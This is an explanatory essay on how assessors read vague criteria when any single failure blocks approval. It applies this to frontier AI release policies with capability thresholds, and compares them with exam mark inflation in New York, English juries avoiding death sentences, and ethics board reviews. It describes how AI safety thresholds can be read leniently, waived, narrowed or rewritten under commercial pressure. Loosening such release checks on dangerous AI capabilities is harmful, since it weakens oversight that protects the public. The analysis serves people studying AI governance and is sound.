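# How evaluators read vague criteria when one failure blocks an AI release

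## Rules under which every criterion must be met

Regulators, safety boards and companies often use a list of criteria to decide whether to approve a new drug, a rocket launch or, since 2023, the release of an AI model. Under an *all-must-pass rule*, also called a conjunctive rule, failing any one criterion blocks approval, regardless of the results on the others. Under a *compensatory rule*, strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. The all-must-pass rule is appealing for dangerous technology because a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is unsafe even if it is bad at hacking.

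The *assessor*, the person or body that judges each criterion, often has some room in how to read it. If a single failure blocks the applicant, does the assessor start reading the criteria in the applicant's favour? Examiners, jurors, ethics boards, drug regulators and flight engineers have worked under rules of roughly this kind, and their experience supports different answers.

Suppose a firm hiring delivery drivers looks at four things: a valid licence, three years without a driving offence, a lifting test, and good judgement with customers. It could score each one, weight the scores and add them up, so that an applicant who is good with customers can make up for a poor lifting score. Or it could set a minimum on each and reject anyone who misses one. Personnel management textbooks, such as eCampusOntario's *Common Decision-Making Models*, call the first method the compensatory model and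 the second the multiple cutoff model.

The licence is a *sharp criterion* because a stated fact settles whether it is met. Good judgement with customers is a *vague criterion*, one that competent assessors can apply to the same facts with different results. A manager who is short of drivers in December can do nothing about a missing licence, but she can decide that the applicant's curt manner on the phone was efficiency. She would then be giving the criterion a *lenient reading*, which means choosing, from its defensible meanings, one that lets the case pass. If the applicant had sworn at a customer, no defensible reading would let him pass, and hiring him would break the rule.

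### How AI companies' policies fit the pattern

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described its basic form in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He called it an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development if it needs more time to put them in place. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability that triggers this requirement. *Safeguards* are the required protections for security and against misuse. A *rule-out* is a finding that a model has not reached a threshold.

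A company writes commitments of this kind for each risk area, and together they make an all-must-pass rule with a particular structure:

(below threshold 1 *or* safeguarded in area 1) *and* (below threshold 2 *or* safeguarded in area 2) *and* so on.

A release is blocked if, in even one area, the assessor can neither rule out that the model has crossed a threshold nor find its safeguards suitable. An assessor who doubts a rule-out can still pass the model if suitable safeguards exist, so the consequences of crossing a threshold can differ greatly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, allows a model at the "High" level to be released with safeguards, but at the "Critical" level it requires the company to halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate.

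METR, a research group that first proposed safety policies for frontier AI, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies included capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Governments have begun to build on these policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable risk tiers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still maps thresholds to safeguards, but the company now recommends the most demanding safeguards for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them if other companies don't.

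Most of the thresholds are vague criteria. In the policies that METR compared, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, OpenAI whether it gave novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Microsoft whether it gave "meaningful uplift". These phrases leave open how much help counts. xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which are precise. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while the science is young. This is a reasonable defence, since a score of 70% on a biology quiz is weak evidence about whether anyone could make a weapon, but the same flexibility makes a lenient reading possible. Anthropic concedes in its policy that one company's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, which is close to saying that the criterion is vague.

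The tests used to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can overstate or understate what it can do. Karnofsky's ideal experiment for the weapons threshold would give the model to some of a group of determined novices and see who managed to produce and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so companies run easier tests, often sets of questions on biology and chemistry. They reason that a model that does badly on these can hardly stand in for an expert adviser. A good score is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised the answers. A bad score can also mislead, because the testers may have prompted the model poorly. Some companies also leave a buffer by requiring safeguards once tests suggest that a model is near the threshold. This wrongly fails some models in order to avoid passing dangerous ones.

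### The arithmetic of false fails

A *false fail* is a failing verdict on something that meets the criterion, and a *false pass* is a passing verdict on something that doesn't. Because one failure blocks the release, even a small rate of false fails on a long list can block many releases that meet every criterion.

If each item has a 5% chance of a false fail and the errors are independent, a system that is safe on every count passes all *n* items with probability 0.95 to the power *n*, which is 77% for five items, 60% for ten and 36% for twenty. Even if every assessor works properly, a twenty-item rule therefore rejects nearly two in three safe systems.

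For 90% of safe systems to pass all twenty items, the assessor has to reduce false fails to about 0.5% per item, since 0.995 to the power 20 is roughly 0.9. If the tests stay the same, this requires a more lenient cutoff, which also lets more unsafe systems through. How many more depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are normally distributed, a cutoff 1.645 standard deviations above the average danger score of safe systems fails 5% of those systems. If the same cutoff catches 95% of systems that are unsafe on that item, their average score is 3.29 standard deviations above the safe average. Reducing false fails to 0.5% moves the cutoff to about 2.56 standard deviations, where it catches only about 77% of the unsafe systems.

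| Items on the list | Safe systems that pass, at 5% false fails per item | False fails per item if 90% of safe systems are to pass | Cut (standard deviations) | Chance of catching an unsafe item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 2.1% | 2.04 | 89% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.0% | 2.31 | 84% |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 2.56 | 77% |

Moving the cut affects the final decision more than it appears from the last column. A system that is unsafe in exactly one of twenty respects passes about 2% of the time before the cut moves and about 21% of the time after. The first rate is so low partly because any of the other nineteen items can falsely fail the system. Systems with several faults benefit less from the change, and one that is unsafe in three respects still passes only about 1% of the time.

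Instead of being lenient, assessors can test more accurately. If they run each test twice and average the results, and the two runs err independently, they can hold false fails at 0.5% and still catch about 98% of unsafe systems. Whoever writes the rule can also loosen it openly. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2005) describes rules that require some minimum number of criteria to be met, of which the all-must-pass rule is the extreme case. Allowing one miss in twenty raises a safe system's chance of passing from 36% to 74%. That might suit a school certificate, but it is hard to defend for an AI release, where the one missed criterion could be the one on biological weapons.

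All these figures assume independent errors, but real errors often have common causes. For example, the same team may prompt the model badly in every area. If the errors on any two items have a correlation of 0.5, a safe system passes all twenty items about 66% of the time, compared with 36% when errors are independent. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it passes 95% of the time, however many items are on the list.

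The lists in AI policies are also short. In METR's comparison, OpenAI tracks three risk areas, Google DeepMind five and Meta two. Each area contains several tests and safeguard requirements, so the effective number of criteria is higher. Even so, anyone who attributes leniency in AI releases to the length of the list has to explain how so few items could produce it.

### Why an assessor might be lenient, or strict

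One explanation for leniency is a *rational correction* for false fails, which add up when every criterion must be met. An assessor who knows that a long list rejects too many good cases may apply each criterion less strictly to bring the overall rejection rate back to a reasonable level. This need not be dishonest.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found a related effect in juries. Their paper, *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled juries that must be unanimous to convict, and showed that this requirement may lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. Feddersen explained why in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*. A juror's vote decides the outcome only if everyone else has voted to convict, and if the others all know something this juror does not, going along with them can seem wise. Coughlan, in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, responded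 by adding mistrials and communication among jurors to the analysis.

The parallel between juries and release decisions is loose, because a jury has many people deciding one question, while a release review may have one assessor deciding many. Still, after nineteen clean passes, an assessor may well conclude that the developer is careful and give it the benefit of the doubt on the twentieth item. That inference is fair only if care in one area is evidence of care in the next.

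If evaluators' leniency is a rational correction for test errors, it should grow with the number of criteria. It should shrink when the tests improve or when their errors are strongly correlated, and there should be none when the list has only one criterion.

*Reluctance to trigger a severe consequence* can affect an assessor's reading even when there is only one criterion. The assessor sees that the case has probably failed, thinks the consequence is far out of proportion, and reads the criterion in a way that avoids it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written after he had joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky recalls "enormous" pressure to find that models lacked certain capabilities, because the company's own policy would otherwise have required it to pause or slow down alone. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,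 list the same incentive among the company's reasons for changing the policy. Neither account depends on the number of thresholds, and a single threshold would have been enough to create the pressure.

If this explanation is right, evaluators should be more lenient when the consequences of failing are worse. Adding criteria should not change their leniency if the consequences stay the same. Making the consequences milder should lead evaluators to openly record more failures.

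*Motivated reasoning* is harder to catch because the assessor wants the case to pass and weighs the evidence accordingly without noticing. Karnofsky grants that vague policies leave more room for it, though he adds that rigid ones have their own problems, such as staff who meet the letter of a requirement and miss its spirit. If motivated reasoning is the cause, leniency should increase with the assessor's personal stake, so an outsider with nothing to gain should judge the same file more strictly under the same rule. A reluctant outsider might not be stricter, since even a person with no stake can balk at a harsh penalty. Another way to tell the two apart is to ask the assessor in confidence whether the case passed, when the answer has no consequences. A reluctant assessor will admit that it failed, while a motivated one will still sincerely say that it passed.

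All three explanations predict more leniency on vague criteria than on sharp ones, so finding that pattern does not help to choose between them.

*Fear of blame* for a wrong approval has the opposite effect. The victims of a bad approval can be identified, and an inquiry can trace the harm to one person's decision. People harmed by a wrong refusal usually never learn what they missed. An assessor who fears blame will therefore ask for more evidence, read doubtful criteria strictly and put off deciding, especially after a public accident. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promise to pause had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, since doing so would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. The same promise thus gave the company a reason to avoid declaring a threshold crossed and a reason to fear releasing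 a model that had crossed it.

Companies do sometimes declare an unfavorable result. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the company's Critical level for cyber capability for the first time. OpenAI may have done this because it feared blame or because the model plainly met the threshold.

### Number and severity

The number of criteria and the severity of the consequences of failure are separate causes, but their effects are easy to confuse. A single criterion can carry a ruinous penalty, while failing any one of twenty might only delay a release by a week. In practice the two tend to rise together, because people write long lists of criteria for things that frighten them and attach heavy consequences to failure. Evidence that assessors are lenient under long, harsh rules therefore fits every explanation above except fear of blame.

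Changing the type of rule also makes changes in assessors' behaviour harder to explain. When an institution replaces a compensatory rule with an all-must-pass rule but keeps the same criteria, a failure that used to lower the score by a few points now fails the whole case. If assessors then behave differently, they could be responding to the new penalty, or to false fails that now block good cases instead of only lowering their scores. A cleaner comparison would either split one criterion into four without changing the penalty, or change the penalty and keep the same list of criteria.

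Evaluators can rationally adjust their standards for the consequences of a mistake as well as for the number of criteria. An evaluator who weighs those consequences will be more lenient when wrongly blocking a release would do more harm, and may be right to. The number of criteria alone can explain only leniency that changes with that number while the consequences stay the same.

### How a criterion gives way

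Lenient reading is one of several ways a case can get past a criterion that might have stopped it. In the earlier example, where a driver fails the lifting test, the manager can hire him anyway and record that she did so. This is a *waiver*, an open decision to proceed although the case fails the criterion. She can also say that he will carry only letters, so the lifting test does not apply to him, which is *narrowed scope*. Or the firm can drop the test for everyone, which is *open rewriting*.

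AI policies provide examples of each. An early template for them, which Karnofsky quotes, contained a waiver. It let a developer continue past its own limits if competitors were racing ahead and it had exhausted other remedies, but the developer had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Williams and Freund found an example of narrowed scope in Anthropic's policy, which dropped radiological and nuclear risks from its list in February 2026 without explanation. As for rewriting, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun to revise its framework after concluding that the Astra model might have reached the Critical level. A rewrite can also make a policy stricter, so the announcement alone is not evidence that OpenAI is loosening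 its framework.

Some of these routes are easier to detect than others. A waiver has a date and a signature, and anyone can compare a new policy with the old one. Narrowed scope tends to appear in a definition or a footnote. A lenient reading looks the same as a pass, so a count of recorded failures and waivers will miss it. One route can also replace another. Where waivers are easy to get, assessors have less reason to read a criterion leniently, so a body that grants many waivers may be reading its criteria quite strictly.

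## School examiners and juries: two settings where leniency was measured

Researchers can measure examiners' leniency from a large set of marks if they can work out how many pupils should have received each score. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) did this for New York's Regents exams in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. In the years they studied, a pupil had to pass five of these exams to graduate from high school: English, mathematics, science, US history and global history. A high mark in history could not make up for a fail in mathematics. The rule was less strict than most release rules in one respect, because a pupil who failed could retake the exam.

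### Inflated marks on the Regents exams

The exams usually mix multiple-choice questions with essays or other open answers. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, added up the points and used a chart to convert the total into a score from 0 to 100. The pass mark was 65 for the standard diploma and, for older cohorts, 55 for a lower one. In mathematics and science, state guidelines told schools to re-mark every paper that scored between 60 and 64, just below the standard pass mark.

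Andrews (2016) reported for Stanford's Graduate School of Education that pupils were five times as likely to get a 65 as a 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Economists call this kind of pile-up *bunching*. Pupils did not have the conversion chart and could not aim for an exact score, so if teachers had ignored the pass mark, the number of pupils at each score would have changed gradually, with no jump between 64 and 65.

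To estimate how many papers teachers had inflated, Dee and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the two pass marks and used it to predict how many papers should have scored near those marks. They then counted the papers missing just below each pass mark and the surplus at or just above it. The two counts were about equal, as they would be if teachers had moved papers across the line. Teachers inflated an estimated 6% of the 1.6 million papers from 2004 to 2010, and 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short.

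Honest second marking cannot explain the surplus. Teachers correcting errors would have lowered some scores as well as raising others, and would not have stopped at the pass mark. In mathematics and science, almost all the surplus scores were exactly 55 or 65. The city's tests for younger pupils also had important pass marks, but the state marked those tests centrally, and their scores do not jump there.

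Teachers had most of their discretion in grading essays. On the June 2009 English exam, a pupil with 17 correct multiple-choice answers and 15 essay points scored 63, and one more essay point raised the score to 67. The line between a three and a four on an essay is vague, so a colleague could defend a teacher who leniently gives the four, but not one who changes a multiple-choice answer. Teachers inflated a smaller share of papers in mathematics and science, where multiple-choice questions carry more weight. They also inflated fewer on a 2001 chemistry exam that had no open questions than on similar exams of the time. The chemistry scores still jump at the pass marks, which suggests that some teachers were willing to falsify results even when the criterion was sharp. Dee and colleagues did not have enough variation to test the effect of question type formally.

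### What ended the inflation

In February 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice. In May the state's Board of Regents banned re-scoring, and in October it ruled that from 2013 teachers could no longer mark their own pupils' exams. New York City tried central marking early, with 164 of its high schools having their exams marked by teachers from other schools in June 2012. The table gives the estimated share of papers scoring just below 65 whose marks teachers inflated.

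| June exams | Who marked, and how | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school, re-scoring allowed | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school, no re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | 0.6% | 1.4% |

In all four years, nearly every pupil had to score 65 or more on each of five exams and faced the same penalty for falling short. Yet the share of near misses treated leniently fell from about two thirds to almost none. An all-must-pass rule therefore does not make leniency inevitable, even when the penalty is serious, if outsiders mark the exams and cannot adjust the result afterwards.

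The fall in 2011 is hard to attribute to the ban alone, because the newspapers had just embarrassed the schools and teachers may have feared being caught. The 2012 comparison is cleaner because all the schools had faced the same publicity and the same ban, but only the pilot schools sent their papers away for marking. City officials told the researchers that they had not picked the pilot schools by any formula, and the two groups had similar earlier results. Nobody observed central marking without the ban on re-scoring, so the effect of outside markers under the old rules is unknown.

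### Why the teachers did it

Pressure on schools to raise pass rates does not appear to explain the inflation. Pass rates affected schools' standing under the federal No Child Left Behind law and, later, under a city scheme that graded schools from A to F. But teachers inflated 60% of near misses before either scheme began, compared with 42% once both were running. Schools that missed their federal targets inflated marks at the same rate as schools that met them, 44%. One experiment offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for hitting targets that included Regents pass rates. Teachers in those schools inflated 41% of near misses, compared with 44% in schools without the offer.

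Dee and colleagues conclude, largely by elimination, that teachers probably wanted to spare their pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, though they say they cannot answer the question definitively. Some of their other findings fit this explanation. Teachers were less likely to help pupils who had many absences or a record of bad behaviour, so they were using what they knew about the pupils. The practice also depended on who was marking. A subject department that inflated many marks in 2004–2006 tended to do so again in 2007–2009 if its teachers had stayed, but showed little such tendency if they had all left.

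This looks more like reluctance to trigger a penalty than like a personal stake in the result. But we can't tell from the scores what the teachers believed. A teacher who liked a pupil may have sincerely thought the essay deserved another point, which would be motivated reasoning. The outside markers' strictness is consistent with both explanations, because they had never met the pupils and so had less reason either to pity them or to overrate their essays.

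The inflation is harder to explain as a rational correction for false fails, because the state already let pupils retake failed exams. At the 5% rate of independent false fails used earlier, allowing one retake of each failed exam raises a competent pupil's chance of passing all five from 77% to about 99%. A teacher who worried only about marking errors could have let the pupil try again. But retaking an exam takes time and can be discouraging, so a teacher might reasonably have wanted to spare a competent pupil from it.

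Dee and colleagues estimate, from what changed after the reforms, that an inflated pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 17 percentage points, so the teachers were right to fear that failing would hurt some pupils. But an inflated pass also lowered the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because pupils who scraped through never had to go back and learn the basics properly. Once the inflation stopped, most of the pupils who narrowly failed retook the exam and passed within two years. The teachers' leniency therefore helped some pupils and held others back, and the teachers couldn't reliably tell which pupils it would help.

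### Juries and the death penalty

Criminal juries offer a better test of severity, because Parliament changed the penalty for many crimes while leaving the jurors' task much as it was. England had about 50 capital crimes in 1688 and more than 200 by 1820, and most of the new ones protected property. Jurors decided the facts that led to the sentence, though they did not choose the sentence itself. Stealing goods worth 40 shillings or more from a house was a capital crime, and juries often valued goods plainly worth more at 39 shillings. The thief was then guilty of a lesser theft and avoided the death penalty. William Blackstone, the leading English legal writer of the eighteenth century, called this "pious perjury".

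A low valuation of a worn coat could pass as a lenient reading, but jurors who undervalued stolen coins were recording something false, because the value of a coin is a precise criterion.

Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, measured the effect of the penalty on verdicts using records from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Parliament abolished the death penalty for shoplifting in 1820, animal theft in 1832, housebreaking in 1833, burglary and robbery in 1837, and rape in 1841. They compared how verdicts changed for each offence after it stopped being capital with how they changed over the same years for offences whose penalty stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all offences alike.

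Across about 105,000 cases from 1803 to 1871, abolishing the death penalty raised the share of defendants whom juries convicted of any offence by 8 to 9 percentage points, and the share whom they convicted of the original charge by 16 to 17 points. Roughly half of the new convictions on the original charge replaced acquittals, and the other half replaced convictions for lesser offences. Among convicted defendants, the share guilty only of a lesser offence fell by 15 points, and the share for whom the jury recommended mercy fell by 6. Once thieves no longer faced hanging, jurors had less need to spare them by undervaluing stolen goods, such as by valuing a coat at 39 shillings.

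The result for the original charge is firmer. The data cover only 25 offences, and when Bindler and Hjalmarsson applied a statistical test suited to so few groups, the rise in convictions of any kind was no longer significant at the usual 5% level, while the rise on the original charge remained significant. *Fitting the punishment to the crime*, a summary from the American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, gives a much larger rise of 22 points for any conviction. That figure does not match the pooled estimate in the study's appendix, and the smaller number is safer to use.

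There is also some doubt about when abolition happened, because for several offences the death penalty stopped in practice at a different time from the change in the law. The main analysis dates the change for sodomy to 1832, for instance, although the relevant act is from 1861. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) examines how such errors affect estimates and revisits the Old Bailey study as one of its examples. Errors unrelated to the size of the effect make it look smaller than it is, but errors related to it can reverse its sign.

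Victims, as well as jurors, could have changed their behaviour. Those who had been unwilling to see a thief hang might have started to prosecute, bringing different cases to court. Bindler and Hjalmarsson found no consistent change in the number of cases, although the mix of cases could still have changed. Felony defendants also gained a full right to a defence lawyer in 1836, a year before burglary and robbery stopped being capital crimes, and conviction rates for felonies rose relative to those for lesser crimes. Some of the comparison offences, such as manslaughter, were felonies too, so comparing against them should remove part of that effect.

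A second change in punishment came from the American Revolution. Before the war, about 75% of sentences were for transportation to the American colonies. When the war made this impossible, courts turned to prison, and the chance of conviction rose by about 5 percentage points. This evidence is weaker because it compares only the years before and after, without a comparison group of unaffected offences. The effect of abolition lasted, as Bindler told the AEA.

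The Old Bailey evidence isolates the effect of severe punishment much better than the exam evidence does. The elements of burglary stayed essentially the same when Parliament stopped hanging burglars, yet juries became more willing to convict defendants of it. A juror is in a similar position to an assessor deciding whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold, because in both cases the severe consequence follows from finding that the criterion *is* met.

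Some of the jurors' caution may have been rational, because a person who cares about mistakes should want stronger proof for a verdict that leads to execution than for one that leads to prison. That would explain extra acquittals in doubtful cases, but it is a weaker explanation for jurors who were sure enough to convict and still understated the value of what the thief had taken. The fall in lesser-offence verdicts therefore suggests that many jurors had objected to the punishment itself.

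### Vagueness and temptation

Teachers altered multiple-choice results and jurors undervalued coins, so evaluators can be lenient even when a criterion is precise. Psychological research nevertheless supports the idea that vague criteria make leniency easier. In *Elastic Justification*, Hsee (1996) distinguished legitimate factors, which people think they should consider, from illegitimate ones, which they want to consider but know they shouldn't. He proposed that people give more weight to an illegitimate factor when the legitimate ones are ambiguous, or "elastic".

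Suppose a teacher is fond of a pupil but knows that this should not affect the mark. If the essay clearly deserves a two, the teacher cannot give it more without breaking the marking guide. If it could deserve a three or a four, the teacher can give it a four and still feel fair. In two studies in different settings, Hsee found that an illegitimate factor had more influence when the legitimate ones were ambiguous. The results also suggested that people were justifying the judgement to themselves. If so, an assessor may exploit a vague criterion even when nobody else will ask for reasons.

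Two studies are limited evidence, but the difference between essay-heavy and multiple-choice exams in New York supports the same conclusion, and those exams had real consequences for the people involved. In both settings, vagueness strengthened the effect of a wish people already had but did not create that wish. These findings therefore give no reason to expect more leniency on the tenth vague criterion than on the first.

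### Changing the number of requirements

New York pupils had to pass five exams for the standard diploma throughout the study, but the scores required for the lower diploma rose. Pupils who entered high school before autumn 2005 could earn the lower diploma with 55 on every exam. The state raised that standard for each later intake and, from 2008, kept the lower diploma only for pupils with disabilities. As 55 mattered less, teachers inflated fewer marks there and more at 65, where failing now hurt the pupil. This is the shift one would expect if teachers were reluctant to trigger a penalty.

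The Regents data contain one rough comparison between a shorter and a longer list. The advanced diploma required pupils to pass the five core exams and additional ones in mathematics, science and a foreign language. Pupils who failed an additional exam missed the advanced diploma but could still graduate. On three such exams, in chemistry, physics and advanced mathematics, Dee and colleagues found that teachers inflated 37% of near misses, compared with 44% on the core exams. If longer lists made teachers more lenient, the additional exams should have had the higher rate. But the penalty for failing them was milder and a different group of pupils took them, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of exams from the effect of the penalty's severity.

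Evidence from French juries of the 1830s comes closer to separating the two, although the change there was in the number of votes, not the number of criteria. The mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson described the episode in an 1837 book, now available as *English Translation of Poisson's "Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements"* (2019). In 1831 a new law raised the majority needed for a conviction by one vote, and the conviction rate fell from 61% to 54%. A calculation based on earlier years had given almost exactly 54%. If jurors had made up for the harder rule by voting guilty more readily, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model suggests they might, the rate would have fallen less than the calculation implied.

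In 1832 another law let juries find mitigating circumstances, which reduced the penalty, and the conviction rate rose to 59%. French jurors seem to have responded to the milder penalty but not to the stricter voting rule. However, Poisson had only national totals and no comparison group, and the voting rule required only one extra vote, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

None of these studies changed the number of must-pass criteria while keeping the penalty the same, so none of them measures how that number affects leniency on each criterion. A school system could measure this by dropping one of five required exams, keeping the diploma and the local marking the same, and counting inflated papers on the other four. If teachers inflate marks to correct for false fails, they should inflate fewer papers on those four exams after the change.

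The expected change would be small. For 90% of competent pupils to pass every exam, markers can wrongly fail 2.1% of them per exam on a list of five and 2.6% on a list of four. If errors are normally distributed, the cutoffs for the two lists differ by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Doubling the list from five to ten would move the cutoff nearly three times as far, so researchers would be more likely to detect the difference.

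## Research ethics boards

In the United States, the boards that review research on human subjects can approve a study, reject it, or send it back for changes, whereas a teacher marking a Regents exam could only pass or fail a paper near the line. An applicant who fails a criterion therefore usually faces some delay and extra work, but seldom loses the whole project.

An *institutional review board*, or IRB, is a committee that must approve a study before researchers can enrol anyone. The main rules for these boards are in the Common Rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services and other federal agencies issued in 1991. It covers research that those agencies conduct or fund, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for studies of drugs and medical devices. In *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes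 for Congress, reported about 2,300 US boards, most of them based at universities.

HHS's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires a board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A study needs approval from a majority of the members present. University officials can stop a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it hasn't. For some low-risk studies, the chair or an experienced member can grant approval or demand changes alone, but only the full board can refuse a study.

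### What the criteria leave open

To approve a study, the board must find that it meets every requirement in section 46.111 of the rule. Most of them are vague.

| Requirement | Vague or sharp? |
|---|---|
| The study minimises risks to subjects | Vague: it must not expose them to risk "unnecessarily" |
| Risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge | Vague: "reasonable" has no measure |
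| Selection of subjects is equitable | Vague |
| Researchers will seek informed consent | Mostly sharp: the rule lists what they must tell people |
| They will document consent, or have grounds not to | Mostly sharp |
| When appropriate, they will monitor the data to keep subjects safe | Vague: "adequate", "when appropriate" |
| When appropriate, they will protect privacy | Vague: the same two phrases |
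| Vulnerable subjects have additional safeguards | Vague: the rule does not say which, or how many |

The second requirement is a compensatory rule inside an all-must-pass rule. A large benefit can justify a large risk, but it cannot make up for unfair selection or a missing consent form. The phrase "when appropriate" gives boards a different kind of discretion. A board can legally narrow the requirement's scope by deciding that a study needs no safety monitoring.

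The rule also lets a board waive consent if, among other conditions, the study poses no more than minimal risk and researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver. Boards differ over when to allow this. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* reports a survey of sites for one international study in lower- and middle-income countries, in which boards at 44 of 60 sites accepted a waiver of consent. Boards accepted it at 82% of the sites that went on to take part in the study and 47% of those that did not.

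### What boards discuss

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule*, recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009. They also read the applications and noted which relevant criteria each one did not adequately address. The board could not rely on the application for those criteria, so the team checked whether anyone at the meeting had raised them.

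| Criterion | Reviews counted | Share in which the board never mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable selection | 52 | 60% |
| Risks compared with benefits | 91 | 57% |
| Safety monitoring | 59 | 54% |
| Privacy | 52 | 25% |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 21% |
| Vulnerable subjects | 55 | 13% |
| Informed consent | 104 | 2% |

When a board approves a study without discussing a criterion, the study passes that criterion by default. This isn't quite a lenient reading, because the board hasn't chosen a meaning for the criterion. Some members may have weighed the risks privately and seen no need to speak. Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* also reported that a board can properly leave some items to its staff, and quoted Lidz as impressed by the discussions, which "just sometimes don't cover everything". *Institutional Review Board Assessment* suggests that silence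 may mean only that a proposal is conventional. That cannot fully explain the silence here, since Lidz and colleagues counted only criteria that the application had left open.

How vague a requirement was only loosely matched how often boards skipped it. Boards nearly always discussed consent, which has the most specific rule, and most often skipped fairness of selection and the balance of risk and benefit, where the rules are least specific. But they seldom skipped the protection of vulnerable subjects, though that requirement is just as vague.

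Lack of time may be part of the reason. In *Human Subjects Research*, testimony to Congress about a GAO investigation, Kutz (2009) cited an earlier GAO finding that some boards spent only a minute or two on a review, often mostly on the consent form. A long list of criteria could weaken each one, even if no assessor wished to be lenient, because a busy committee does not get to the end of the list. This effect of the number of criteria would be separate from any correction for false fails. Measuring it would require giving similar boards lists of different lengths and the same amount of time.

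### The same procedure, different verdicts

The rules for research on children show how much competent assessors can disagree. A board cannot approve a study that offers a child no prospect of direct benefit if the risk is more than "a minor increase over minimal risk". Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than children ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations, but the rules do not define a minor increase.

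In 2002, Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 board chairs, about 84% of those eligible, and asked them to classify procedures on healthy 11-year-olds (*How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards*, 2004). The table shows how the chairs classified five of the procedures. The remaining chairs for each procedure did not know.

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
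|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| Confidential survey of sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography, which records electrical activity in muscles | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |

The blood draw was the only procedure that a majority of the chairs rated as minimal risk. The chairs disagreed because they read the same words differently. Pressure cannot explain the disagreement, since they had no applicant to please or study to lose.

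Many chairs were also stricter than the federal definition of minimal risk. Shah and colleagues note that a car trip across town at rush hour carries about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for a child, and few people would deny that such trips are part of daily life. Yet 59% of chairs put a drug study with the same risk in the category that a board must refuse. Allergy skin testing is a routine medical test, but 70% of chairs rated it above minimal risk. Chairs who said they relied heavily on the federal definition were, if anything, more likely to put a blood draw in a higher category. California Healthline's *Recent JAMA Study Looks at Risk Standards for Child Enrollees* relayed a similar finding from later coverage, that boards routinely reject experiments much less risky than ordinary childhood.

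Many of the chairs were lenient when judging benefits. Sixty percent said they would count psychological counselling as a direct benefit to the child even though the study did not need it, and 10% would count payment, although the official guidebook said that payment was not a benefit. Counting these things makes it easier to approve a risky study. So the same group of assessors can be strict on one criterion and lenient on another.

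The survey measured the opinions of chairs, who might vote differently after hearing their colleagues. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) reports on actual reviews of a single brain-injury study for 66 hospitals in 18 European countries. Fourteen countries classed the study as observational, France and Hungary as interventional, and Serbia as both. Approval took one day in Serbia and Romania and 535 days at one British centre. National laws and procedures differ, so vague criteria account for only part of that spread.

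American experts disagree in much the same way about research that uses only existing records. In *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk*, one participant said a conservative institution might rate a study of sensitive, identifiable records above minimal risk while other institutions would not. The rating can determine whether researchers need everyone's consent.

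### The fictitious device

Some boards are businesses that review studies for a fee, which gives them a reason to keep applicants happy. In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators tested three of them by inventing a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators kept the study plan vague in places and chose boards that asked for relatively little initial paperwork.

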